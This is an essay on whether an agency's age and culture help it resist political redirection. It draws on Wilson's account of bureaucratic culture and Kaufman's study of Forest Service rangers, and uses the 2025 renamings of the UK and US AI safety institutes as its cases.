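# Organizational culture and agency age as resistance to political redirection

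## What political redirection is, and why age and culture might resist it

Political redirection is a change that a political superior imposes on what a government agency does. It can range from a new name to abolition. New presidents and ministers regularly attempt it because they take over agencies that their predecessors built, staffed and directed toward other goals. Political scientists have long argued that such agencies are hard to redirect. Long-serving staff have their own view of the job and teach it to recruits, and a leader who may be gone in two years must rely on people who expect to stay for twenty to carry out orders. On this account, an old agency with a strong culture has some protection from redirection that a young one lacks.

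Two recent cases seem to fit. On 14 February 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in the press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute is a state research body that tests advanced artificial intelligence systems for dangerous capabilities. On 3 June, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither body was two years old. The US Forest Service, by contrast, has worked under presidents of both parties since 1905, and Herbert Kaufman's study of its rangers made it a textbook case of an agency with its own character.

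The difference in age may not explain the difference in fate. The two institutes were young, but they were also small, had no statute of their own, and worked on a subject that had become politically prominent.

### Principals, cultures and two kinds of age

A principal is a political superior entitled to direct an agency, such as a president, minister, department head or legislature. The term comes from economics, where a principal engages an agent and has to worry about whether the agent does the work. Congress and the president become principals when they delegate rulemaking and law enforcement to officials, according to LibreTexts' *Principal Agent Problems*, a chapter in an open textbook. They can hold hearings and demand reports, but this monitoring achieves little without rewards or punishments, and vice versa.

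Organizational culture is a lasting, shared way of thinking about an agency's central tasks and working relationships. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the American political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that each agency builds its culture on its critical tasks, the work that staff must do well if the agency is to cope with its main problem. According to The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012), the people who do an agency's basic work, whom Wilson called operators, define the culture by what they do, how they do it, and how they pass on accepted methods. Recruits adopt the agency's values as their own through socialization. Where operators and managers widely share and endorse the culture, the agency has a sense of mission.

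Agency age is the number of years since the agency began work, and staff tenure is the number of years a person has worked there. The two often rise together, but a century-old agency may have recently lost half its staff, and a new one may open with people who did the same job elsewhere for decades. Neither measures the strength of a culture, since people can work together for thirty years without agreeing on the agency's purpose.

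Legal protection is distinct from culture, though easily mistaken for it. A statute that fixes an agency's duties, or a rule that makes its staff hard to dismiss, constrains a hostile minister whatever the staff believe. Wilson blamed much of the inflexibility of American agencies on the political system around them rather than on the bureaucrats, and observed that reformers trying to fix one weakness often create new rules that make adaptation impossible. An old agency has usually been through more reforms, so it may be slow to change simply because it has accumulated more rules.

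### A scale of redirection

People can disagree about whether a redirection took place. Lutnick promised that the old standards would no longer limit innovators, which sounds like a sharp break. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, read the same announcement as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Such disagreement arises partly because "redirection" covers acts that differ greatly in severity. Most of them fall into seven steps, ordered roughly from mild to severe.

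| Step | What the principal changes | Whose cooperation the principal needs |
|---|---|---|
| New name | The agency's title and public description | Almost nobody's inside the agency |
| New leaders | The head and senior managers | Willing successors |
| New tasks | What operators do each day | The operators |
| New reporting line | The department or official above the agency | The departments that lose and gain it |
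| Withheld publications | What the agency may release | Managers who clear releases, and staff who do not leak |
| Removal of staff | Who does the work | Personnel officials, within employment law |
| Abolition | Whether the agency exists | The legislature, where a statute created the agency |

Whether a change needs the staff's cooperation matters more here than the exact order. A minister can often change an agency's name with a signature, and the staff's shared convictions can't prevent it. New tasks are harder to impose because operators, who have their own habits and opinions, must carry them out. Culture should therefore be most able to resist new tasks. Where a principal can bypass the operators, protection has to come from law, money or political allies.

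An agency can therefore yield at one step and resist at another. Staff who lose an argument over the agency's name may still run the same tests. The British renaming partly fits this pattern. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that the institute's work "won't change", but the same UK government release removed bias and freedom of speech from its focus and added a team on criminal misuse.

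Later events separated the steps further. The American body now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it has stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) through both renamings. The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats the June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". In July 2026, the British institute kept its name but moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, under a reorganisation set out in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

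That reorganisation also broke up the institute's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Rishi Sunak had created only in 2023, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. The department and the institute were nearly the same age, so age can hardly explain why the department was abolished while the institute was only moved.

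A prime minister who wants only a new reporting line may end up with new staff too. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*.

### The argument as a chain

The idea that age protects an agency from redirection combines several claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true. Over years of work, an agency's tasks become settled. Settled tasks and socialization give staff shared norms. Staff then reinterpret, delay or refuse new orders that violate those norms, so the agency continues much as before.

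An agency that has done one kind of work for decades will usually know what its work is. But some old agencies have several conflicting jobs and never settle which comes first, while a young agency with a narrow job may know its work within months. If either pattern is common, age is a poor guide to whether an agency's tasks are settled.

Settled tasks need not lead to shared norms, either. Two field offices can do the same job and disagree for years about what doing it well means. Recruits may also bring their norms with them, which would be a harder problem for the argument that age builds culture. Doctors, economists and machine-learning researchers form much of their idea of good work before any agency hires them. If a two-year-old agency full of such people proved as cohesive as a fifty-year-old one, the cohesion would be due to their profession and to whoever hired them, and the agency's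 age would have added little.

The next step in the argument is that shared beliefs affect how staff act. In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage*, Brehm and Gates combined formal models and computer simulations with surveys, observational studies and administrative records to study what influences whether American officials work on a policy, shirk it or sabotage it. If the argument is right, shirking and sabotage should be more common when staff with strong shared norms receive an unwelcome order. But many officials share the norm that elected leaders decide, and a strong culture of that kind would lead them to obey promptly. Staff who object may also resign, leaving fewer people in the agency who hold their norms. This step would fail if surveys found staff united against a new policy and the records showed them carrying it out on time.

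Claims that an agency resisted need some care, because "the agency" is usually shorthand for people within it. Brehm and Gates (2015), in *Bureaucratic Politics Arising from, Not Defined by, a Principal-Agency Dyad*, contrast research that treats an agency as a unified whole with research that follows individuals. They prefer the second approach because its mechanisms are clear and can be checked, while the first tends to hide conflicts inside the agency. They grant that the first is useful for understanding how an agency performs overall. Judging whether culture explains resistance, though, requires evidence about individuals, because a few stubborn managers in an otherwise compliant office do not amount to a culture.

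Finally, resistance can fail. Senior officials in modern democracies rarely defy leaders openly, and a decision that an elected leader takes and keeps backing will almost always stand. But leaders have limited attention and can look closely at any one agency only now and then. The last link therefore implies that agencies whose staff stall will end up further from what the principal wanted than agencies whose staff comply. If both kinds of agency end up equally close to what the principal wanted, and equally quickly, the prediction is wrong. And if an agency stays on course because a statute requires it to, or because the minister lost interest, the staff's norms did not cause the result.

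### Resisting, outlasting and serving

Observers sometimes say an agency has "absorbed" a new principal, which can mean three different things. An agency resists when the principal gives an order and the staff do something else. It outlasts a principal when the staff comply, perhaps grudgingly, and return to the old work once the principal leaves. It serves a new principal without changing its core work when the principal wants that work done or has no particular wish to stop it.

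These look identical from a distance because the agency does much the same things under a different government. Telling them apart requires a record of what the principal ordered, what the staff then did, and whether anything changed when the principal left.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed loss of human control over AI among four subjects for the British institute's early evaluations. In November 2026, the institute's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read the warning out to a parliamentary committee and said he wanted a G20 agreement on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The subject had survived two changes of prime minister,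 but the letter is not evidence of resistance, because Burnham welcomed it.

Resistance can be good or bad. The stubbornness that keeps food inspectors honest when a minister wants them to ignore violations can also stop a newly elected government from doing what voters chose it to do. An agency's age and culture help predict whether its staff will resist, but not whether they are right to do so.

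### The two institutes at their founding

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers announced in April 2023. The prime minister announced the institute itself on 26 October, and a week later the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, described the change to a House of Lords committee as a move to "a more permanent structure". The institute sat within DSIT. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI, and it began with three functions: evaluating advanced systems, conducting foundational safety research, and helping governments, companies and the public to exchange information. It was not a regulator and could not stop a company from releasing a model. The Biden administration announced the American institute on 1 November 2023, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Department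 of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), and placed it in NIST, part of the Commerce Department. The US Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) lists its planned work as evaluating the most advanced models, helping to develop standards for testing them and for authenticating AI-generated content, and providing test environments for outside researchers. This work supported duties that an executive order had given the department that same week. The American institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

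Their exact age at renaming depends on the starting date. Counted from early November 2023, the British institute was fifteen months old and the American one nineteen. Counted from the Taskforce, whose research team became the institute's initial core, the British institute was about twenty-two months old. The American figure may be too high because it counts from the institute's announcement rather than from when its work began. When the commerce secretary named Elizabeth Kelly as the first director, NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* still said the institute "will be established".

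By any of these counts, there had barely been time for norms to form through the work itself. The British founders did not entirely want norms to become fixed. In their founding paper, they expected the institute to adjust its activities as the field changed, and the AI Security Institute still describes itself as designed "like a startup in the government". By mid-2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, with experience from industry, universities and nonprofit laboratories. If its researchers shared norms at the renaming, they had probably brought many of them from those places.

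## How daily tasks become an agency's culture: Wilson's account

Wilson's explanation of how an agency gets its character includes the norms that people bring from earlier jobs. In *Bureaucracy*, he discusses circumstances, beliefs, interests and then culture in the part of the book on operators, well before he turns to executives and presidents. On his account, anyone who starts from the mission statement or the organization chart will probably misread the agency.

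Wilson began with cases in which people with comparable resources got different results because they organized the work differently. Law & Liberty's *Competency in Administration*, an essay written for the book's twenty-fifth anniversary, recounts his examples. In 1940 the German army let its combat units adapt their tactics on the spot, and they surprised the French. Some American states ran orderly prisons while similar prisons elsewhere were violent. The same school could get very different test results under different head teachers.

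### From vague goals to definite tasks

Many agencies have official goals too broad to guide daily work. In his review of the book, a policy consultant who writes as davekasten gives the example of promoting "the long-range security and well-being of the United States". A junior diplomat can't work out the day's tasks from that. Wilson called a goal operational if staff could tell whether they had reached it. Paying each pensioner the right amount on time is an operational goal, and the Social Security Administration, which runs the American public pension system, could build its routines directly on it.

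When an agency's goal is vague, the situation often decides the task. A patrol officer who walks into a street fight has to stop it, whatever the police chief's priorities are that year, and after enough fights officers come to see keeping order as the job. What staff can measure also shapes the task. Inspectors at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American workplace regulator, can spot a missing guardrail and write it up in minutes, but a chemical that may make workers ill twenty years later is much harder to deal with. As davekasten recounts, the inspectors concentrated on clear-cut safety violations, even though the health hazards mattered more.

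Colleagues, past jobs and professional training also shape how employees approach their work. Soldiers under fire, often out of their officers' sight, fight largely because of the handful of people beside them. In a new agency without an established routine, employees may rely on habits from their previous jobs. When the United States created the Economic Cooperation Administration in 1948 to run the Marshall Plan for European recovery, its first recruits arrived with different ideas of what the agency was for. Professional training can divide even an old agency. At the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, lawyers and economists worked under the same statutes but judged cases differently. The lawyers liked cases they could bring to trial, partly because trial experience helped their careers, while the economists wanted to know whether a case would benefit consumers.

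Wilson thought that officials' personal opinions affect their work less than one might expect, and matter most where the job is loosely defined. He also thought that pressing circumstances make people with different politics behave much alike. His former student John DiIulio, in The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies*, quotes his view that officials' choices reflect "the full array of incentives operating on them", including their own convictions, the need to manage a workload and the expectations of colleagues.

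A new minister's mission statement is another broad goal, and operators will interpret it in light of the same situations, training and colleagues as the last one. To change the work itself, the minister has to change something that affects it more directly, such as whom the agency hires, what it measures or what earns a promotion.

### From tasks to a sense of mission

Wilson compared the culture that grows out of repeated tasks to an individual's personality. He thought this culture changes slowly, if at all, as one generation of staff hands it to the next.

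When managers also endorse the culture, the agency has a sense of mission. Law & Liberty explains that operators then know without asking how to do things and which shortcuts are acceptable. They can also tell when they have done the job properly, so managers can supervise them less. An executive who tries to change the mission risks losing these benefits and often meets considerable resistance.

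Wilson also described three problems that culture causes. Operators give less energy and fewer resources to tasks outside the culture. If an agency contains more than one culture, the adherents of each compete for control of the agency. Staff also resist new tasks that seem to threaten the dominant culture.

The US Air Force illustrates the competition. Pilots dominated it in the early 1950s, and many of them saw flying bombers as its real work. It was hard to get attention for intercontinental missiles, which need no pilot. An outsider who spoke of "Air Force culture" then would have meant the pilots' culture, which the missile engineers would have disagreed with.

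The Social Security Administration is the fullest example of resistance to a new task in davekasten's review. Its employees were so attached to sending pension cheques on time that they cheered when the agency extended its opening hours to nights and weekends. Then the agency had to administer disability benefits. Staff who had helped almost everyone who came in now had to judge whether a claimant was really unable to work, and many claimants disputed the decision. The agency missed its deadlines, morale collapsed and quarrels with Congress followed.

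Culture may not fully explain the missed deadlines. Judging disability is much harder than checking someone's age, so even an enthusiastic staff might have missed them. The food stamp programme is clearer evidence that officials care about more than money and size. It accounted for two thirds of the Agriculture Department's budget, yet the department tried to give it away. The uniformed services also accepted lower budgets in return for less oversight from the Pentagon.

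Culture can also differ between levels of an agency. The Regulatory Review describes Wilson's managers as shock absorbers between the operators and the political world, while executives protect the agency's territory and find its resources. A new government usually appoints the executives, who are furthest from the daily work, so it can replace them without changing the agency's culture.

### The TVA, the FBI and the Army

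Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 and made it responsible for flood control, navigation, electric power, fertilizer, reforestation and the development of a poor region. Its three directors disagreed about which mattered most. Invention & Technology's *Crisis Behind The TVA* describes a quarrel that endangered the whole project. Wilson used the case to show how outside interests help to define an agency's tasks. The TVA ran its farm programme largely through the region's agricultural colleges, whose existing clients then shaped what the programme did.

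In electric power, the TVA's engineers had something definite to build. Under David Lilienthal, the director most closely identified with power, the agency brought electricity to seven states and built a dozen dams, according to Asterisk's *The First Prophet of Abundance*. Its engineers came to care most about producing cheap power and gave less attention to other responsibilities.

A rival history, SUNY Press' *Power Plays*, attributes the TVA's early development to New Deal conflicts, the politics of policy networks and "ruthless domination". If that is right, the power engineers' culture was largely the result of a political victory. Wilson's theory can accommodate this, since he counted founders' choices among the causes of culture. But the rival history weakens the idea that repeated work is enough to settle what an agency will value, because someone had to decide which work the staff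 would repeat.

J. Edgar Hoover shaped the culture of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) after taking charge in 1924, when the bureau was sixteen years old and had a poor reputation. He raised the standards for recruits, imposed strict discipline and had agents work on crimes they could solve. An agent interviewed witnesses, collected evidence and closed the case. Drug enforcement didn't fit this pattern. It depended on informers and undercover purchases, exposed agents to bribery and never ended. As davekasten notes, FBI officials did not want funding for it because nobody could "solve" drug trafficking as an agent could solve a kidnapping.

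The bureau's later history fits poorly with the idea that age and a strong culture make an agency hard to redirect. Hoover died in 1972, after 48 years in charge. His successors Clarence Kelley and William Webster moved agents from easy cases that looked good in the statistics to organized crime, fraud and political corruption. In 1982 the attorney general gave the bureau authority over drug crimes alongside the Drug Enforcement Administration. The bureau was more than sixty years old and had one of the strongest senses of mission in American government, yet it changed a good deal within a decade. Hoover himself may have been the main obstacle. The change may also have been smaller than it looked, since agents who moved from car theft to fraud were still investigators building cases. The history of one agency isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

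Wilson was interested in an agency's core tasks, and the Army's changed much less than its frequent reorganizations would suggest. After the Second World War, the Army reorganized its divisions repeatedly, first for a nuclear battlefield in the 1950s and then for more flexible fighting in the 1960s. Through most of this period, officers kept preparing for a war between large armies in Europe, and they took the same methods to Vietnam, where they faced guerrillas.

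### What a principal can observe

How much a principal can do about this depends on what he or she can observe. Wilson sorted agencies into four types by whether managers can observe operators' work and whether they can observe its results. The last column of the table shows what each type means for a principal.

| Type of agency | Is the work observable? | Are the results observable? | Examples | What a principal can control most easily |
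|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Tax collection, pension payments | Volume, speed and accuracy |
| Procedural | Yes | No | Workplace inspection, an army in peacetime | Rules and methods |
| Craft | No | Yes | An army at war, many kinds of investigation | The goal, and who is hired to pursue it |
| Coping | No | No | Diplomacy, school teaching | Very little beyond budgets and appointments |

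A principal has the most control over a production agency. If a minister wants pension claims processed faster, the figures will show within weeks whether staff have complied, and their private opinion of the policy hardly matters. But staff can sometimes satisfy a measure without doing the work. Law & Liberty cites the Veterans Administration, where staff falsified records to hide long waiting times.

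In a procedural agency, the principal can see whether staff follow the rules but has little idea whether the rules achieve anything. Commanders of a peacetime army can inspect the barracks every morning and still not know whether the army would win a war. Principals tend to try to redirect such an agency by adding procedures. Operators may follow them all, making the change look complete, while the problem the procedures were meant to address persists.

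Craft agencies depend most on what their staff believe about good work. A detective interviews a witness alone, and a platoon leader makes decisions in combat out of the general's sight. Their superiors learn later whether the case held up or the platoon took the hill, but a good result can conceal bad conduct, and a failure may not be the fault of the people involved. Managers therefore rely on a professional ethos, the standards that operators apply to themselves because they identify with the craft. Wilson thought a sense of mission and professional standards help prevent abuses that supervision would miss. Law & Liberty notes that commanders also tend to loosen peacetime rules in combat, because following procedure matters less once victory is at stake.

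This ethos can help or hinder redirection. A principal can set a craft agency a new goal and judge the outcome, but has trouble checking a specialist's claim that the goal is unrealistic or needs another two years. The kind of work gives staff plenty of room to go slowly on an order they dislike, but it doesn't create the wish to resist, and staff who believe in obeying elected leaders will not use that room.

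Coping agencies give staff even more freedom, but a determined leader may bypass them. Henry Kissinger, one of Wilson's examples of an effective secretary of state, achieved many of his diplomatic breakthroughs by going around the State Department's career staff. They kept their routines but lost influence over the decisions he cared about. Obscure work doesn't protect an agency's budget either. A minister who can't tell what the staff are achieving may find it easier to cut them, since nobody can point to a visible loss.

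### Adding tasks and changing them

Wilson did not regard resistance to innovation as a defect, because people create organizations to replace improvisation with routine, and an organization that changed its routines at every request would lose their benefit. But he noticed that government agencies change constantly, mostly by addition. An executive sets up a new unit or programme beside the existing ones, and the operators carry on as before. When the State Department had to improve the security of American embassies, it could give the job to specialists without altering what diplomats did or what earned them promotion.

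Staff readily accept a peripheral task of this kind. Changes to the core task are rare because they require operators to work differently and often to value different things. This distinction helps test claims of successful redirection, because a principal can announce a new priority, fund an office for it and produce an impressive list of activities within a year while most staff have never dealt with the new office.

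Executives have their own reasons to make additions and leave the core task alone. According to Law & Liberty, Wilson thought that agencies seek autonomy above all and avoid provoking people who might bring in Congress or the White House. A fight over the core task attracts that kind of attention. It also takes time, and political appointees have little of it. In *Implementing Change*, a chapter on reforming American intelligence agencies, Zegart gives a median of 3.3 years in office for cabinet secretaries, against an average of seven for the heads of companies. In the years after the September 2001 attacks, eight people held the FBI's top counterterrorism post, for about a year each. Drawing on Wilson's cases, Zegart adds that public managers have far less freedom than private ones to reshape their organization's mission or to hire and fire.

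davekasten used to think that a government facing an urgent new problem should use its existing agencies. After reading Wilson's account of these obstacles, he came to suspect that it should sometimes create new agencies whose staff want the job. He mentions possible threats from superintelligent computer programs as a problem that might need one. This is a sensible way around resistance to an unfamiliar task, but it helps only the principal who founds the agency. A successor who dislikes the task will find a staff chosen for their commitment to it, and few other groups that depend on the agency's survival.

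### Does culture protect an agency from new principals?

Wilson's examples mostly concern agencies that are asked to do a new kind of work, which staff neglect, resist or try to pass to someone else. An agency's culture shapes how staff respond whether the request comes from a newly elected president or a committee chairman who has been in Congress for thirty years. A president who wants more of what the staff already do should meet very little resistance, whatever his party. Wilson's argument is therefore narrower than the claim it is often cited to support, that an old agency can withstand a hostile government.

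Wilson made the firmest statement on the other side in an earlier book, *The Investigators* (1978), a study of the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration. He attacked the "top-down" view of bureaucracy and argued, in a passage quoted by The Regulatory Review, that leaders and reformers cannot have an agency's activities "chosen, defined, revised, or discarded" to suit their goals. The passage concerns what agencies do and how well they do it. It does not show that they are protected from a government that dismisses the staff or closes the office, since that government does not need to revise how the staff work.

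Wilson called it "impossible" to make the bureaucracy accountable to the president "in any comprehensive or enduring way", Law & Liberty reports. Culture is only part of the reason. Congress competes with the president for control and can protect an agency it likes. Wilson also thought that Congress "retains enormous influence over the bureaucracy" and could get its way if it knew what it wanted, which it usually didn't. An agency may therefore escape presidential control because Congress is pulling it in the other direction. If Congress and the president agreed on a change, the agency would lose much of that protection and would have to rely on its staff's convictions to resist.

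A British government normally controls Parliament, so an agency there has less chance of playing one principal against another. Yet according to Law & Liberty's summary, Wilson found British bureaucracy often more resistant to political challenge than American bureaucracy, because it relied more on professionals directing themselves. Here he does come close to saying that professional norms protect officials from politicians. But those norms belonged to a career civil service, and a specialist office staffed from outside would not automatically share them.

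Wilson attributed an agency's culture to its tasks, recruits and founders, not to its age. Hoover remade a sixteen-year-old bureau by changing its tasks and recruits.

### Can culture explain any outcome?

Much of this argument is open to the complaint that "culture" can explain any outcome. A theorist can say that officials refused a new task because it clashed with their culture, or accepted it because it was compatible. The FBI avoided drug cases under Hoover and took them up ten years after his death, and a theorist could attribute both decisions to the bureau's strong sense of mission.

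Scholars' definitions of culture make this worse. In *Organizational culture*, a thesis that reviews the field, Schultz (2005) found writers who described culture as strong, weak, unitary, made up of subcultures, something to manage, and a passing fad. In one definition he quotes, culture is an "unseen and unobservable force" that is always behind observable activities. If the only evidence for such a force is the behaviour it supposedly causes, no behaviour could count as evidence against it.

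Explanations of disasters show how easily this happens. The night before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers at a contractor warned that cold weather could make the rocket's seals fail. A manager at NASA, the American space agency, rejected the warning, and the top executives never heard it. The Regulatory Review attributes the accident to the different cultures of operators, managers and executives. This is plausible, but if the manager had postponed the launch, someone could have praised NASA's engineering culture with equal confidence, even though the facts about the agency the day before would have been the same.

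Wilson claimed less for his theory than some of his readers do. He warned that the book "is not very theoretical", according to The Regulatory Review, and doubted that anything deserving the name of organization theory would ever exist. He chose his cases for what they illustrate, so they don't show how often staff with a strong culture accepted an unwelcome task without resistance. davekasten points out that several organizations Wilson praised, including the FBI and the Army Corps of Engineers, had very different reputations within about ten years. Either their cultures changed faster than his theory would suggest, or their good reputations had made their cultures look stronger than they were.

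The best reply to the complaint is that Wilson tied culture to critical tasks, which an observer can record before any conflict begins. The observer can also record whom the agency recruits, how it trains them and what it promotes them for. Someone who visited a Social Security office before the disability programme arrived would have seen clerks applying a simple rule to people who were nearly all entitled to their money. The visitor could have predicted that these clerks would struggle with contested judgments, and that an office whose staff already assessed doubtful claims would handle them better. If both offices had struggled equally, the difficulty of the work would have been a better explanation than culture.

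Some evidence suggests that culture follows the work closely enough for such predictions. Schultz describes a 1998 study of a large Danish insurance company by Geert Hofstede, a Dutch researcher known for measuring cultures with surveys. Hofstede looked for three subcultures that an earlier theory had linked to three kinds of work, and found them: one among administrative staff, one among those who dealt with customers, and one among managers and specialists. The study supports the link between tasks and culture, but it did not test the link between culture and resistance because it did not follow employees through a change of leadership.

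A fair test of the second link would need predictions written down before a new principal takes office. A researcher would list each agency's critical tasks, its recruits' backgrounds and the orders its staff should find hardest to accept, then record how staff responded to those orders. The theory would look doubtful if staff carried out orders that clashed with their tasks as promptly as those that matched them, or if they obstructed both kinds equally. Equal obstruction would suggest that they objected to the new principal or feared for their jobs, whatever the work involved.

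## How the Forest Service secured conformity: Kaufman's account

While Wilson drew his examples from dozens of agencies, Herbert Kaufman, a political scientist at Yale, kept returning to one, the US Forest Service, for more than sixty years. His doctoral dissertation, *Field Man in Administration* (1950), examined how the Service influences the behaviour of a district ranger, and *The Forest Ranger* (1960) took up the question again. Wilson thought that the Service's founder had given it a lasting sense of mission, as Apple notes in *Changing Social and Legal Forces Affecting the Management of National Forests* (1997). Kaufman wanted to know what happens further down, where the leaders of such an agency depend on people they rarely see to make the decisions they would have made themselves.

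### Five rangers and the pressures on them

A district ranger looked after one part of a national forest. According to *Administrative Behavior in Public Sector*, a summary of Kaufman's book by the podcast Talking About Organizations, rangers fought fires, managed commercial development, provided for visitors and protected the land, usually far from colleagues and superiors. Kaufman did an ethnographic study of five rangers in different parts of the country, observing their work closely.

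Kaufman began with the reasons why rangers might have managed their districts differently. Instructions from Washington could get lost or garbled before reaching them. People who work together develop their own rules, and each ranger had personal preferences about the job. Rangers also lived among people who wanted things from the forest, and after some years a ranger might care more about those people's needs than about the Service's, which Kaufman called capture. Finally, the Service's leaders professed a belief in decentralization, so it would have been hard for them to announce that Washington would run every district.

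The federal forests had been poorly staffed before, in the nineteenth century, when jobs went to supporters of winning politicians. *Professionalism versus Politics*, a chapter in an open textbook, quotes a description of the timber agents who ran the early forest reserves. According to that description, they included "watchmakers, bookkeepers, veterinarians, saloon operators", and most were out for personal gain.

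Kaufman's rangers behaved very differently. They felt that they used a great deal of discretion, Apple reports, yet the Service generally approved of what they did. Five districts are too few to establish how common this was. In *Let's Look Again* (2017), a late reply to a critic, Kaufman explained that he had covered only the management of the national forests, not the Service's research or its dealings with states and industry. He also hadn't set out to judge the Service's policies, so he counted a ranger who faithfully carried out a bad policy as a success.

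### Decisions made before the ranger faced them

Kaufman sorted the Forest Service's methods into three sets: making decisions in advance, detecting departures from them, and giving rangers the will to conform. A hypothetical case shows how the methods he described worked together. A rancher who already grazes cattle in the forest asks the ranger for permission to add forty more.

Senior staff made much of a ranger's decision in advance by trying to anticipate the situations he would face and describing what to do in each. As Kaufman explains in *Procedural Devices Preforming Decisions*, a chapter of his book, the ranger then had only to identify the category a case belonged to and follow the steps for it. Kaufman called such decisions "preformed". Some rules allowed a ranger to act, some required him to, and others forbade it.

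The rules filled the Forest Service Manual. A former employee, commenting on the blog post *FS story of the week remote but not remote enough* (2020), remembered "huge green binders full of directives" from Washington and the regional office. He had read Kaufman's book in the early 1970s, after his first season, and came to see rangers as lords of medieval fiefdoms who owed allegiance to a king but could make some decisions of their own. He thought the Service still worked that way in 2020.

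The ranger looks up the rules on grazing. If forty animals are more than he may approve himself, he has to send the request to his superiors for clearance. If a colleague thinks the cattle will foul a stream, a higher office can settle the dispute. His budget and work plan may allow only two days for checking pastures when a proper check would take five, in which case refusing is simplest. People in Washington have already made most of the decision without having heard of this rancher.

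The ranger is left to judge the facts, such as whether the pasture can feed forty more cattle. If he has been drinking coffee with the rancher for ten years, he may overestimate how much grass there is.

### Finding out what rangers did

The second set of devices dealt with this weakness. Rangers had to keep official diaries, which recorded when they visited a pasture. Some employees kept them for most of their working lives. *Arnold R. “Barney” Standing Diaries* (2011), published by the Service's Intermountain Region, covers 1926 to 1962 and runs to 383 pages. Rangers also had to file reports, and inspectors could compare the paperwork with conditions on the ground. If a ranger had recorded a thriving pasture in June and the inspector found it bare in July, the ranger would have to explain the difference.

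Kaufman counted some less obvious arrangements as means of detection. Higher offices provided overhead services to the districts and learned a good deal about them by handling their paperwork. Members of the public could appeal against a ranger's decision, so a neighbour who wanted the same pasture might bring the matter to the supervisor's attention. Transfers were also a means of detection, since a new ranger takes over the old one's files and pastures and has little reason to cover up for him.

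Inspectors couldn't catch every lapse this way, but they probably didn't need to, because a ranger who expected somebody to check would hesitate to do the rancher a favour.

### Rangers who wanted to conform

Close supervision is expensive, and no one can do enough of it in a large forest. The Forest Service therefore needed a third set of methods, which Kaufman described as developing both the will and the capacity to conform. Both mattered because a willing ranger who knows nothing about grass will make mistakes, and a skilled one who hates the policy will find ways around it.

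The Service started by "selecting men who fit", in the words of one of Kaufman's headings. It hired foresters, trained them further and promoted from within, so a ranger's superiors had usually followed the same path. Frequent transfers gave rangers wide experience and made them less subject to local pressure. Apple, drawing on Kaufman, adds that transfers also made the Service the only constant in a ranger's life. Shared language and symbols added to this effect. On short-staffed districts in the early years, the ranger's wife often worked for the Service too, which, together with the frequent moves, left the family with few competing attachments. Forest History Society (2018) describes wives sorting the mail, preparing correspondence and operating switchboards without pay.

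Gifford Pinchot, the first chief, had planned for unity from the beginning. He recruited selectively, imposed a strict code of conduct and thought that his 350 foresters should "stand closely together" because there were so few of them. He had also corresponded at length with his old teacher in Germany, Dietrich Brandis, who, according to Apple, advised him to establish a pattern of work in one ranger district and then copy it in others. The uniformity that Kaufman found half a century later therefore owed a lot to deliberate choices and to an imported profession.

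By the time the ranger considers the forty cattle, he probably doesn't want to approve them. His teachers explained what overgrazing does to a hillside. He may be in another state in three years, so the rancher's friendship matters less to him than his supervisor's good opinion. He refuses, and feels the decision was his own. Kaufman called the result voluntary conformity.

### Whom the rangers obeyed

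Rangers of this kind could withstand political pressure from a rancher or a local timber company. According to one historian whom Apple cites, the Service managed millions of acres without giving in to dominant local groups. But the rangers did so by conforming to the Service's own leaders, so Kaufman's book is awkward evidence for the idea that a strong culture protects an agency from redirection. If outsiders gained control of the leadership, the same methods that protect districts from local control could be used to carry out the outsiders' orders in every district.

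A new chief who wanted more cattle in the forests could rewrite the Manual's instructions on grazing. Work plans would then set aside time for issuing permits, inspectors would ask why a good pasture stood empty, and promotions would go to rangers who had filled theirs. This would be harder for a chief whose rangers had never paid much attention to Washington.

He could turn some of the devices around faster than others. The last column of the table gives rough estimates based on how each device works. These estimates are not Kaufman's findings.

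| Device | How it held rangers to policy | Time a new chief would need to turn it to a new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Manual and directives | Described the steps for each kind of case | Months, unless a statute fixes the steps |
| Budgets and work plans | Allotted money and time to each kind of work | A year or two, if Congress agrees |
| Diaries, reports and inspections | Exposed departures from policy | Very little, since inspectors can check against any policy |
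| Transfers and promotion | Rewarded loyalty and loosened local ties | Several years |
| Recruitment and training | Supplied people who already agreed | Most of a career |

A chief in a hurry would therefore control what rangers had to do long before he controlled what they thought. Whether they would then go along with him would depend on why they had conformed voluntarily before. A ranger who had refused the cattle because he believed in following the Service's leaders would approve them under the new chief. But a ranger who had refused because, as a forester, he believed that overgrazing ruins land would have reason to stall.

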